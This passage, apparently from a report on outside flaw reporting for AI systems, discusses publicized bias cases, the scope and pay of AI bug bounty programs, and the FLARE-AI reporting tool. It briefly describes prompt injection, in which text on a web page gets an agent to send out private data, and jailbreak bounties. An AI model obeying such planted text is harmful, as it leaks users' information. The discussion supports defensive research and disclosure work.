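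But other people soon found the same pattern. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) describes tests in which users who mentioned being alone with a Briton were advised to have a cup of tea, while those who mentioned being alone with someone of Indian or Pakistani descent were given emergency numbers. In at least one exception, a user mentioned a Haitian and was told that nationality makes no difference. *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* (Imperatrice, 2026) repeats the experiment with several models and origins. News sites have a reason to print the most striking answers, and these reports don't count results over hundreds of searches. Still, it's unlikely that the answers about Africans and South Asians were the alarming ones each time by chance alone.

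Saliou extended the test to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To varying degrees, all three tended to favor the Western nationalities she tried and disfavor several African ones. All three also presented Roma people as dangerous from the start. The results can't be used to rank the companies, because only Gemini responded to the bare statement. According to Hajdari, ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when the statement was turned into a direct question.

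Google quickly acknowledged the problem, writing on X that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. Hajdari dates this reply to August 20, three days before the comedian's video, so either someone else had complained earlier or one of the dates is wrong. By August 26, HuffPost had repeated the prompts and received requests for more context or general answers from Google's AI instead of the earlier results. Twitter, by comparison, had taken eight months to change its cropping tool after users complained.

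HuffPost's check has the same weakness as the second test of the face-analysis software, because it reused prompts that Google had already seen in the news. Google could have removed the embarrassing answers by adding a rule for sentences that begin "I'm alone with a". A better check would ask about situations that nobody had publicized, such as having a new neighbor or a prospective tenant, change only the nationality, and repeat each question many times.

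The fix may also have made the answers less useful. Some women who type that they are alone with a man are afraid, and the police number could help them. Google could have treated nationalities equally by showing the number every time. Giving everyone a vague answer also treats them equally and attracts less criticism, but it isn't obviously better for the person asking.

Hajdari's account includes a reply from Google but mentions none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no second test of ChatGPT or Claude. Yet the finding about Roma people concerned all three companies and was arguably the more serious one. Hajdari notes that Roma people face some of the highest rates of discrimination in Europe, and that prejudice against them often goes unrecognized. The public outcry was about a famous search engine and a large, visible minority. A group that most of the public doesn't sympathize with will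 have more trouble getting a company to respond this way.

### When a study finds bias in every model

A week after the comedian's video, LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the episode to a much larger study, StereoTales, in which the AI testing company Giskard examined 23 models in ten languages. Every model, including those from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, reproduced harmful associations about groups of people.

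Finding the same tendency in 23 models is better evidence of a general problem than a handful of searches, and it makes the Google episode look less like one company's carelessness. The cause probably lies in something the models have in common, such as the text they learned from. Google's quick repair is therefore less likely to have fixed the cause, since changing the answers to one kind of search doesn't change what the models share. According to LeMagIT, these stereotypes are also harder to evaluate, explain and control than they seem.

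A finding that applies to every developer may well put less pressure on any one company, though, because each can point out that the other 22 models have the same problem. The comedian's two searches were easy to repeat and embarrassed one company, and a newspaper could check a few days later whether anything had changed. *Gender Shades* combined some of the strengths of both. It used a systematic test and gave each company a number that customers could compare with its competitors' and that the researchers could measure again.

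A broad study can get some of this effect by publishing a score for each model and announcing a date for the next round. The scores would have to come from the same questions and judges. Otherwise they would be hard to compare, as success rates in red teaming are. Giskard would also need to keep some of its questions private, or developers could train their models to do well on the published ones.

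### When a company overcorrects

Companies under public pressure can also overcorrect. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures showing Nazi-era German soldiers and US Founding Fathers as people of color. AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) describes this as a possible overcorrection for long-standing racial bias in AI systems. That is an outside interpretation, but it fits Google's explanation that it had been trying to produce a "wide range" of results.

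For years, critics had complained that AI systems favored white people. Showing a mixture of people makes sense when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, since there are doctors of every race, but it produces nonsense when the user asks for a particular group of people in the past. A developer that tests only for the complaint it has heard will miss this problem, because more variety always looks like an improvement on that test.

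The second outcry also brought a fast response. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from making images of people while it worked on a new version, TechCentral reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). The pause stopped the offensive pictures, but it also took the tool away from everyone who had used it for harmless pictures of people.

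Outsiders should still report bias, even though companies may overreact. The first complaints were justified, and the developer was responsible for testing its repair. But the episode shows why a report should include more than examples of bias. If a finder only shows that pictures of doctors are nearly all of white men, the easiest repair is to add variety everywhere. A report that also includes requests where the answer should not change, such as pictures of particular historical figures, helps the developer notice if it has gone too far. Similarly, a good set of test questions for the searches about nationality would include some where a warning about danger is appropriate.

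### Reporting in private or in public

All of these cases involved publicity, so they provide little evidence about how developers respond to private reports. If someone emails a developer about a bias and the developer quietly fixes it, neither has much reason to tell anyone. A developer that ignores a private report leaves no public record either. Private reporting may therefore work better or worse than the published cases suggest.

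Publicity can make companies react quickly. Google changed its answers within days in 2026, and in 2024 it apologized for Gemini's pictures and withdrew the feature just as quickly. The three face-analysis companies took months, but they are the only ones whose improvement researchers measured with the original test. Faster responses may be worse, because the quickest responses are to block a type of question or switch off a feature, while improving the underlying model takes longer.

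Telling a developer about a finding privately can help the developer and sometimes the public. The developer can check whether the finding is sound before anyone accuses the company of racism, and it has time to find a better fix than blocking the affected output. But without a deadline, the finder depends entirely on the developer's goodwill. Users also keep trusting the system in the meantime.

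The best arrangement is probably the one used with the face-analysis companies, which heard the findings first, with the public hearing them soon afterward and the companies named. The delay can be short, because a developer should need only a few weeks to rerun 400 pairs of career questions and say whether it finds the same gap. If the repair takes longer, the developer can say so publicly and give a date, so users at least know about the problem while they wait.

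Publishing bias findings without the companies' names would probably remove much of the effect. Amazon and Kairos could read about the problem in competitors' products, yet they did no better than the audited companies had before the audit. If companies don't act on findings about named rivals, they are even less likely to act on findings that name no company. The organizers of DEF CON 2023 left the names out, perhaps to get eight companies to take part. Organizers could instead agree to withhold names for a fixed period, unless a law requires earlier publication, as New York City's rules do for bias audits of hiring software.

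Researchers could run a trial to test the effect of naming developers publicly. After finding a similar bias in the products of 12 developers, they would tell all 12 privately, immediately publish the results for six chosen at random, and publish the other six results six months later. Just before the second publication, they would retest all 12 products with questions that no developer had seen. If naming had no effect, the chance that all six named products would improve more than all six of the others would be 1 in 924. Users of the other six products would learn about the bias half a year late, so researchers should not run such a trial on a bias that could deprive people of jobs or benefits.

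## What company programs accept and pay for

Someone who finds a bias and wants to report it privately needs a developer that accepts such reports, and most developers don't ask for them. Published policies show which reports each company promises to consider and how much it pays, but not how its staff handle the reports they receive.

### A study of 264 AI companies

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made the largest survey of these policies. They chose companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner, because many businesses that advertise AI barely use it. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which many websites use to publish a contact for security reports. They found 168 policies and used archived copies to trace changes back to 2018.

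About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, 16% had a reporting policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no reporting channel. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that build their own models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

The next table counts how often policies put a type of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
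|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares count only policies that mention the flaw. The 45% for harmful output is therefore ten of 22 such policies, in a sample of 264 companies. The harmful-output category also includes "insecure" output, such as text that another program runs without checking, which is an ordinary security problem. Piao and colleagues estimate that only 5% of the companies accept reports about discrimination, toxicity or misinformation. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its counts work out to 14%.

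The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) tell people who find AI flaws what to do with them. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and the travel site Skyscanner, encourage such reports and give testers extra help such as definitions and examples. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, which then included OpenAI, direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.

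The 115 "silent" companies (44%) have a policy or a contact address but haven't updated it for AI. They may still accept AI reports. For example, Cursor, a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentions AI flaws. Of the 103 "restrictive" companies (39%), seven refuse AI reports and 96 have no reporting channel. The "restrictive" label makes the industry look more hostile than it is, because it groups companies that refuse reports with young companies that have never written a policy.

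### Policies compared with real incidents

Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cover at length in their policies, fell in categories that each made up less than 10% of the incidents.

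The comparison is rougher than these figures suggest. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist answer than a data leak that a company fixes quietly. A low number of thefts could also mean that security programs work, in which case it would not be a reason to stop paying for them.

Still, the pattern fits the economic model in which a company sets its bounty according to its own losses. Copying an AI model takes valuable property from its developer, and nine of the ten policies that mention such copying accept reports of it. When a chatbot gives women worse advice, the women bear most of the loss, so under this economic model the company would offer less for reports of the problem.

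### Why companies exclude harmful content

The most common reason companies gave for excluding problems, found in eight policies, was that the finder could not show a measurable effect on security. Seven policies described the behavior as expected. Skyscanner's, for example, called some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five excluded problems that testers cannot reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two argued that no patch is possible. OpenAI made this last argument when it opened its security bounty in 2023, saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

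Google's main argument against paying for jailbreaks is that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. That makes sense when a user has worked hard to make a chatbot swear, but not when a user asks an ordinary question and is harmed by biased advice. Calling the behavior expected is an even weaker reason, because the complaint about a biased model is that it behaves this way all the time.

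The argument about patches is partly right, since bias rarely has a quick fix, but a company can add a safeguard, warn users or withdraw a feature without fixing the underlying model. Piao and colleagues' paper takes the phrase in its title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* and presents it as a typical reason for putting harmful content out of scope. But Google used the phrase to explain why abuse risks need protective measures instead of a simple fix, and its program accepted reports of such risks. The program did exclude jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute.

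Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google received more than 140 reports in the first year after it began offering rewards for flaws in generative AI. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which was close to the rate for all of Google's bounties. The rules excluded jailbreaks, so this rate is weak evidence about the hardest cases.

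Piao and colleagues don't recommend that companies accept content harms in their bounties. They compare AI developers to makers of spell-checkers, who aren't expected to keep their products from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. This is a poor comparison for bias, because a spell-checker doesn't write the message. Piao and colleagues do want companies to set up separate channels for safety reports and to share data with outside researchers.

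### Terms at the largest developers

Policies have changed since the study's data ended in August 2025. The table shows five programs at three developers. The terms for OpenAI are the latest published by the company and the press. Those for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026.

| Program | Pays for | Top reward | Open to |
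|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities in its products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that defeat all of its safeguards on a set biology test | $50,000 | Private |
| Anthropic, model safety | New jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation |
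| Google, AI | AI systems that take harmful actions or leak user data, theft of models, some other abuse | $20,000 | Public |

None of the five programs lists bias. Google excludes hallucinations and answers that merely break its content policies, and asks users to report content problems inside the product, according to OffSeq's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's policy has the most welcoming language, saying that it will "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns". But its largest rewards for model safety have been for jailbreaks that could help someone do great damage. The top reward for these rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000. OpenAI (2026) similarly doubled its biology reward in July and made the program permanent.

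Microsoft has a separate severity scale for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that it had revised its AI bounty terms more often than any other company, mainly to adjust pay. Microsoft's definition of an adversarial input requires a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which excludes a biased AI adviser that gives favorable results to 60% of men and 50% of women. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, and the institute listed no comparable program at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

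The rules on publication also vary. When OpenAI confirms a security vulnerability and gives it an entry in the public CVE catalog, it lists the entry on its own site and credits the finder on request. Anthropic's jailbreak program requires a nondisclosure agreement, and so did OpenAI's biology program in June. Such an agreement is reasonable when the finding is a way to get help with a weapon. In Piao and colleagues' sample, only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure. Under the other policies, finders may not learn until after they report whether they will lose the reward if they publish.

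### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) partly reversed its earlier position and began paying for reports of some problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Most of the program concerns agents. For example, an attacker might place text on a web page that gets a user's agent to send out private information. OpenAI accepts a report of such an attack only if the attack works at least 50% of the time.

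The threshold makes reports easy to check, because ten tries will almost certainly reproduce an attack that works half the time. But it can exclude serious attacks. If 1,000 agents read a page that hijacks one agent in ten, the attacker gains control of about 100. The June essay calls the threshold far too high for this reason. It also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts partial or probabilistic attacks with a large effect if the finder can show that the result isn't a "one-off fluke". OpenAI has not explained how the two rules fit together.

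The threshold covers only hijackings, but applying it to bias would exclude nearly everything. For example, the career adviser tells 60% of men and 50% of women to negotiate. In matched pairs of conversations, it encourages only the man 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), only the woman 20% of the time, and otherwise gives both the same advice. Even if it encouraged only 20% of women, it would encourage the man alone in 48% of pairs, still below the threshold.

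OpenAI could keep the 50% rule for bias by applying it to the whole test instead of a single answer. A checker who reran a test with 400 pairs would usually find the same gap again if it were real, and would find one only about 5% of the time if it weren't. This would fit the rule about flukes, under which finders are already asked for evidence of a pattern.

Two other conditions would still make it hard to claim a bounty for biased advice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must be one that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm, and the report must include clear steps for fixing it. Biased advice can cause harm without an attacker, and an outsider who can't see the training data can rarely say how to remove the bias. OpenAI adds that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A company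 could easily describe fairer advice as a general improvement.

OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bias report might qualify if it shows that the bias comes from one feature, such as a stored user profile that passes the person's sex to the model, because the developer could then remove that feature. Bias from the model's training would probably not qualify.

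### How much the safety program has paid

A few days after the launch, the program's Bugcrowd page showed two rewards averaging $500, Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The June essay reports six rewards, with an average over the previous three months of $250, the minimum payment. The two counts are consistent if OpenAI made about four more payments in the spring, which would bring the total to roughly $2,000. That is less than a third of the $7,500 maximum for one report given in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

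The two accounts differ on how long this took. The essay dates the start of the program to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI may have run it less publicly until then, in which case the rate of six rewards over the program's life is even lower.

The essay's most likely explanation for the low count is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possibilities it lists are that few people know about the program or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. The number of rejected reports would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't publish it. If only 20 people had sent reports, the obvious problem would be publicity, whereas with 2,000 the rules or the quality of the reports would matter more. The essay's proposal that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports is sensible, and would also keep finders from working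 on problems that don't qualify.

By the same week in March, the security program had rewarded 417 vulnerabilities in three years. Its recent average payout was $590.95, although the advertised maximum had been $100,000 for a year. Advertised maximums are therefore a poor guide to what a typical finder earns, probably in the jailbreak programs too.

### Whether higher pay brings better reports

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its security rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the middle of the pay range for a finding rated medium or above is now, on average, over four times what it was. The largest base reward stayed at $100,000, so most of the increase went to findings below the top. OpenAI also added a multiplier for high-quality reports, a five-tier loyalty program, and separate bonuses for testing new features. Pogorelec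 mentions no increase for the safety program. The most valuable security report can now earn about 23 times as much as the most valuable safety report.

The timing suggests that OpenAI expects better pay to attract better work. Google's experience in 2024 partly supports this, since a higher top reward brought more excellent reports but hardly more newcomers. The research that Piao and colleagues review finds that offering a bounty increases the number of reports, often at a lower cost than in-house security work, but this doesn't show whether a company that already pays should pay more.

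OpenAI could use its own reward increase to study how higher pay affects the reports it receives. It is applying the new rates to reports it had already received but not yet paid for, and paying the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. The higher rates cannot have motivated those finders, so their reports make a good baseline for later ones. The safety program could serve as a rough control if its pay stays the same. The comparison would not separate the effect of the higher ranges from that of the bonuses, because OpenAI introduced both at the same time.

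GitHub, which hosts software projects, pays more to researchers with a good record. According to its *Next chapter* (2026), they can join an invitation-only tier that pays $20,000 for a high-severity finding and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Everyone else gets $5,000 and $10,000. Researchers qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. This gives skilled newcomers a reason to start, since a single critical finding can triple their future rate. It offers almost nothing extra to someone who has found one problem and doesn't plan to look for another.

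There is little evidence of companies paying for reports of bias. Skyscanner comes closest to openly inviting them, with a sample query for what it calls "AI Bias Testing". Piao and colleagues mention bias as an example of an issue for which companies introduced specific rewards in 2024, but they name no company or amount. So at least one company has probably been willing to pay for a bias report, but there is no published record of anyone collecting such a reward from a standing program. Raising rewards would have little effect until developers put bias in scope, because finders won't spend weeks on a report that the rules exclude.

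### The flood of AI-written reports

Several companies restricted their programs in 2026 because AI had made plausible-looking reports easy to produce. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp rise in reports that include no working demonstration, describe attacks that fail on inspection, or cover problems the program already excludes. GitHub doesn't object to AI tools and uses them itself, but it now rejects reports that only describe what an attacker might do. Minor findings that lead to a small fix earn company merchandise instead of money. From July, people without a track record could submit at most four reports while they established one.

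Apple began limiting how many reports each researcher can have open at once, and researchers who reach the limit reportedly must wait 30 days (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*). The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared program for widely used software, stopped taking new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

In March, Google complained about AI-generated reports of invented or trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software until 2027, because the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain of that software and has kept its other bounties open, including the one for AI, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug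 Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

Companies react so strongly because staff spend much more time finding each useful report when fewer reports are useful. If checking a report takes half an hour and one report in six is useful, staff spend three hours for each useful report. If AI tools lower that share to one in 50, staff spend 25 hours, and useful reports wait in the same queue as the rest.

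OpenAI's increase a month after Google's suspension shows that companies don't have to respond to a flood of submissions with restrictions. OpenAI has engineers who use its models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes, so checking submissions may take it less work than it takes other companies. Its multiplier also rewards finders for supplying a reliable demonstration, so they do part of the checking. A smaller company without such tools may have to limit submissions.

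### What this means for reports of harm

A company that opened a channel for any kind of AI harm in 2026 would have to expect the same flood, and false reports of bias could be harder to spot than false security reports. Testing an invented vulnerability shows that it doesn't work. But if someone had an AI agent test 1,000 topics for a gap between men and women, about 50 would show a gap by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if no real gap existed. The reports on those 50 topics would still contain real conversations and correct counts.

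The developer could remove most of these by rerunning all 50 with new samples, since only two or three false gaps would appear again. Software can do this without much human time, though testing 400 pairs takes 800 conversations for each report. Somebody still has to judge whether a confirmed gap is unfair. The developer could discourage mass submissions by asking finders how many topics they had tried, but it would have trouble checking the answers.

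Some of the limits that security programs adopted would be harder for ordinary users to meet than others. GitHub's cap of four reports hardly matters to someone with a single complaint, but its demand for a working demonstration matters a lot. A woman who suspects that a chatbot gave her worse advice than her brother has one pair of conversations and probably can't run 400. Under the rules for security reports, the staff would close her message as incomplete.

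A developer could instead keep an unpaid channel open to everyone and pay only for reports whose results it can reproduce. Most people who flood bounty programs presumably want money, so an unpaid channel should attract less spam. When several users raise the same suspicion, the developer could write the paired test itself and split the reward among the first to report it. This would pay people for noticing a problem even if they couldn't prove it, though it would lead to some arguments about who was first.

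The public knows almost nothing about what happens to reports sent through unpaid channels. Piao and colleagues call for research into which department receives them. A developer that published how many reports of bias it had received, tested and confirmed would give users some reason to keep sending them.

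## How flaw reports are written, sorted and shared

Suppose a job seeker has test results showing that a chatbot suggests lower salaries to women than to men. To report this, she has to find someone who accepts such reports, supply the details they need, and tell every other company whose chatbot has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues studied this process by comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients.

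### Twelve places to send a report

AI developers run four of the 12 systems, and security organizations run three. The other five are three public databases, a bounty platform owned by Mozilla, and a reporting framework from the OECD. The table describes all 12 as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| System | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
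| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
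| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a database of AI controversies | All three | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | All three | 7 | 29 | No |

The salary gap counts as a hazard until someone can show that it has cost a woman money. That is hard, because she would have to prove that she would otherwise have asked for a higher salary and got it. Only the last five systems in the table accept hazards, and none of them belongs to a company that could change the chatbot. The OECD's system isn't open to the public, though some governments use it to share information internally. The job seeker's best route to a developer is probably a form like OpenAI's form for reporting content, if she is willing to call her finding an incident.

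Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Someone who tested the chatbot at work, or who is in a pay dispute with an employer, may not want to give a name. But if a report is anonymous, the developer can't ask the finder for missing data.

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Finders wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail, and the forms reflect that disagreement, ranging from seven fields to 53. Eight of the systems have some process for sharing reports or coordinating disclosure, but developers rarely seem to tell competitors about a flaw they may have in common.

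### How FLARE-AI sorts a report

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

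The site then shows only the questions that fit the type of report. Six fields are required: an identifier for the finder, the AI system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier doesn't have to reveal who the finder is. Finders who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields.

The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so software can interpret it. A database can import the file without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the layout that CERT/CC or another recipient uses. The site suggests recipients based on the product and the type of flaw, and the finder chooses among them. Finders can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

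An early version of the form had one severity scale. During the consultation, academics objected that some problems look minor to each user but become serious when millions of people encounter them, so the form now has separate ratings for individuals and for society. The consultation also led the designers to rename "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the old label could suggest that the reporter had broken the rules.

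Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. This is a better test than asking for opinions, but they already knew how to write a report. Academics were the largest group consulted, with 14 of the 49 places, and the list has no category for ordinary users. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a different gap, that most of the organizations were North American or European.

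### A worked example

Suppose the job seeker is filling in the form for the salary gap. She asked the chatbot what salary to request for each of 400 job offers, once as a man and once as a woman, and changed nothing else. The suggestions averaged $92,000 for men and $88,000 for women. If the gaps within pairs have a standard deviation of $20,000, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about $2,000 to $6,000.

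| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm so far? Useful to an attacker? | No and no, so the report is a hazard |
| System | Name of the chatbot, model, version and mode; reached through the company's website with memory switched off |
| Time and place | Dates of the test; country of the tester |
| Description | Suggests lower salary requests to women than to men with the same job, experience and city |
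| Expected behavior | The same figure, on average, for both |
| Evidence | All 800 answers, the exact prompts, both averages and the confidence interval |
| Steps to reproduce | New conversation for each prompt; order of prompts shuffled |
| Impact | Economic; moderate for one user, high for society |
| Affected people | Women who use the chatbot to negotiate pay |
| Policy | The developer's public commitment not to discriminate |
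| Other systems | Results of the same test on two other chatbots |
| Publication | Not yet public; planned in 60 days |

The part of a report that identifies the AI system needs the most care. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name like "Claude" is too vague, because it covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems have a field only for the model's name, or leave other details to free text. If the job seeker had used the chatbot inside a recruitment site, the site's hidden instructions might have caused the gap. The model's developer would then look for the cause in the wrong place, and both companies would need the report.

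Existing forms are also poorly suited to reporting evidence and results for other systems. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that any report about a model's outputs include a measure of how often the bad output appears. A form with seven fields doesn't prompt for this measure, so the finder has to think of it herself. Each developer's form covers only its own products, so a finder with results for three chatbots from different developers would have to fill in three forms. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has published or plans to, although recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

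A woman with a single pair of conversations could complete the six required fields, so FLARE-AI is more open than a bounty that requires a working demonstration. However, her report would be weak evidence without others like it. Longpre and colleagues cite a proposal by Dai and colleagues to pool users' reports to find problems after a system's release, but FLARE-AI can't do this as long as it keeps no copies of reports. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compares it to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages. Both have a reporting form, but somebody else would have to count the complaints about salaries submitted through FLARE-AI.

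### From the developer's desk to an appeal

FLARE-AI deals with writing and sending a report. The proposal by Cattell and colleagues for coordinated flaw disclosure covers what the developer does next. The developer first checks whether the examples support the finder's claim, then decides whether the behavior contradicts the model card. It may reject the report because the examples don't match the claim, the use is out of scope, or the sample is unrepresentative.

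If a developer rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the developer's data and examine it in confidence, which makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds. In the salary case, the developer might claim that the gap disappears across all its users' conversations. The panel could check those conversations without showing them to the finder. The judges at DEF CON 2024 acted as such a panel, but they handled one model, whose developer had agreed to take part. A company that sells a chatbot has less reason to accept an outsider's ruling.

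A model card may not cover salaries. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a "common use" clause, under which flaws in a use become reportable once that use passes some threshold, such as a set percentage of users, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't specify the threshold. To enforce the clause, an outside body would need either access to the developer's usage data or a survey of users.

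The proposal also calls for software that reruns accepted examples on every new version, since a repaired flaw can come back. This would work well for the salary report if the software compared the averages for men and women. Checking whether each old prompt still gets the same answer would be useless, because the wording varies from one run to the next. As with the face-analysis portraits, the finder should probably keep some of her prompts secret.

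### Databases and coordinators

The best-known alternative to reporting a flaw to the developer is to make it public. The AI Incident Database covers near harms as well as harms, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What experts can learn tracking AI harms* (2026). It can record an event without the developer's permission, so the record remains even if the company ignores it. But Cattell and colleagues point out that such databases don't coordinate disclosure and give developers no way to reply. An entry can persuade readers that chatbots give women bad advice but never reach an engineer who could investigate.

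More incident databases may follow. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national hub in the US that would use the OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, and it accepts some overlap with security databases. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, presented a draft called SAFE for sharing reports of incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov (2026), in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Reporting near misses is useful when an agent almost deletes a customer's files, but biased advice rarely produces an event that anyone would recognize as a near miss.

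Unlike the databases, CERT/CC has staff who contact the affected companies. As early as 2021, Jonathan Spring, Allen Householder and other researchers there asked in a thought experiment what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security holes. They found no clear line of communication with the academics who study flaws in algorithms. Since July 2026, FLARE-AI has been connected to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the staff review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build on their models.

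Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and works at the institute that houses CERT/CC, gives a good reason for this step: a person who spots a problem in one model isn't checking whether other companies' models share it, but a coordinator can. CERT/CC can then issue a CVE number and a public notice.

The salary report would probably get no further than the review on this route. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and lower salary advice damages none of the three. Even security flaws in AI have fit the catalog poorly. Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems, and they describe a way of getting past an AI malware detector that received a notice from CERT/CC but no CVE number.

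*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a parallel catalog for hazards, called Common Flaws and Exposures, with a neutral body to assign the numbers. The finder and the developer would first examine the problem together. The number would let a newspaper, a regulator and three developers know that they were discussing the same salary gap. It would also outlast the model version in which someone found the flaw.

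The most ambitious plan is the Disclosure Coordination Center, proposed in a 2025 paper by 34 authors that Longpre and Appel summarize. The center would receive standardized reports, route them to everyone able to help, from data suppliers to app makers, and publish them after a delay. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the center would keep a public record of what developers did about each flaw. FLARE-AI carries out the routing part of this plan but leaves decisions about timing to the finder and the recipients.

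### What finders went through

Stanford HAI says people who find a flaw usually have two bad options: emailing the developer and hearing nothing more, or posting the flaw on social media. Few finders have published detailed records, and most who have were security researchers.

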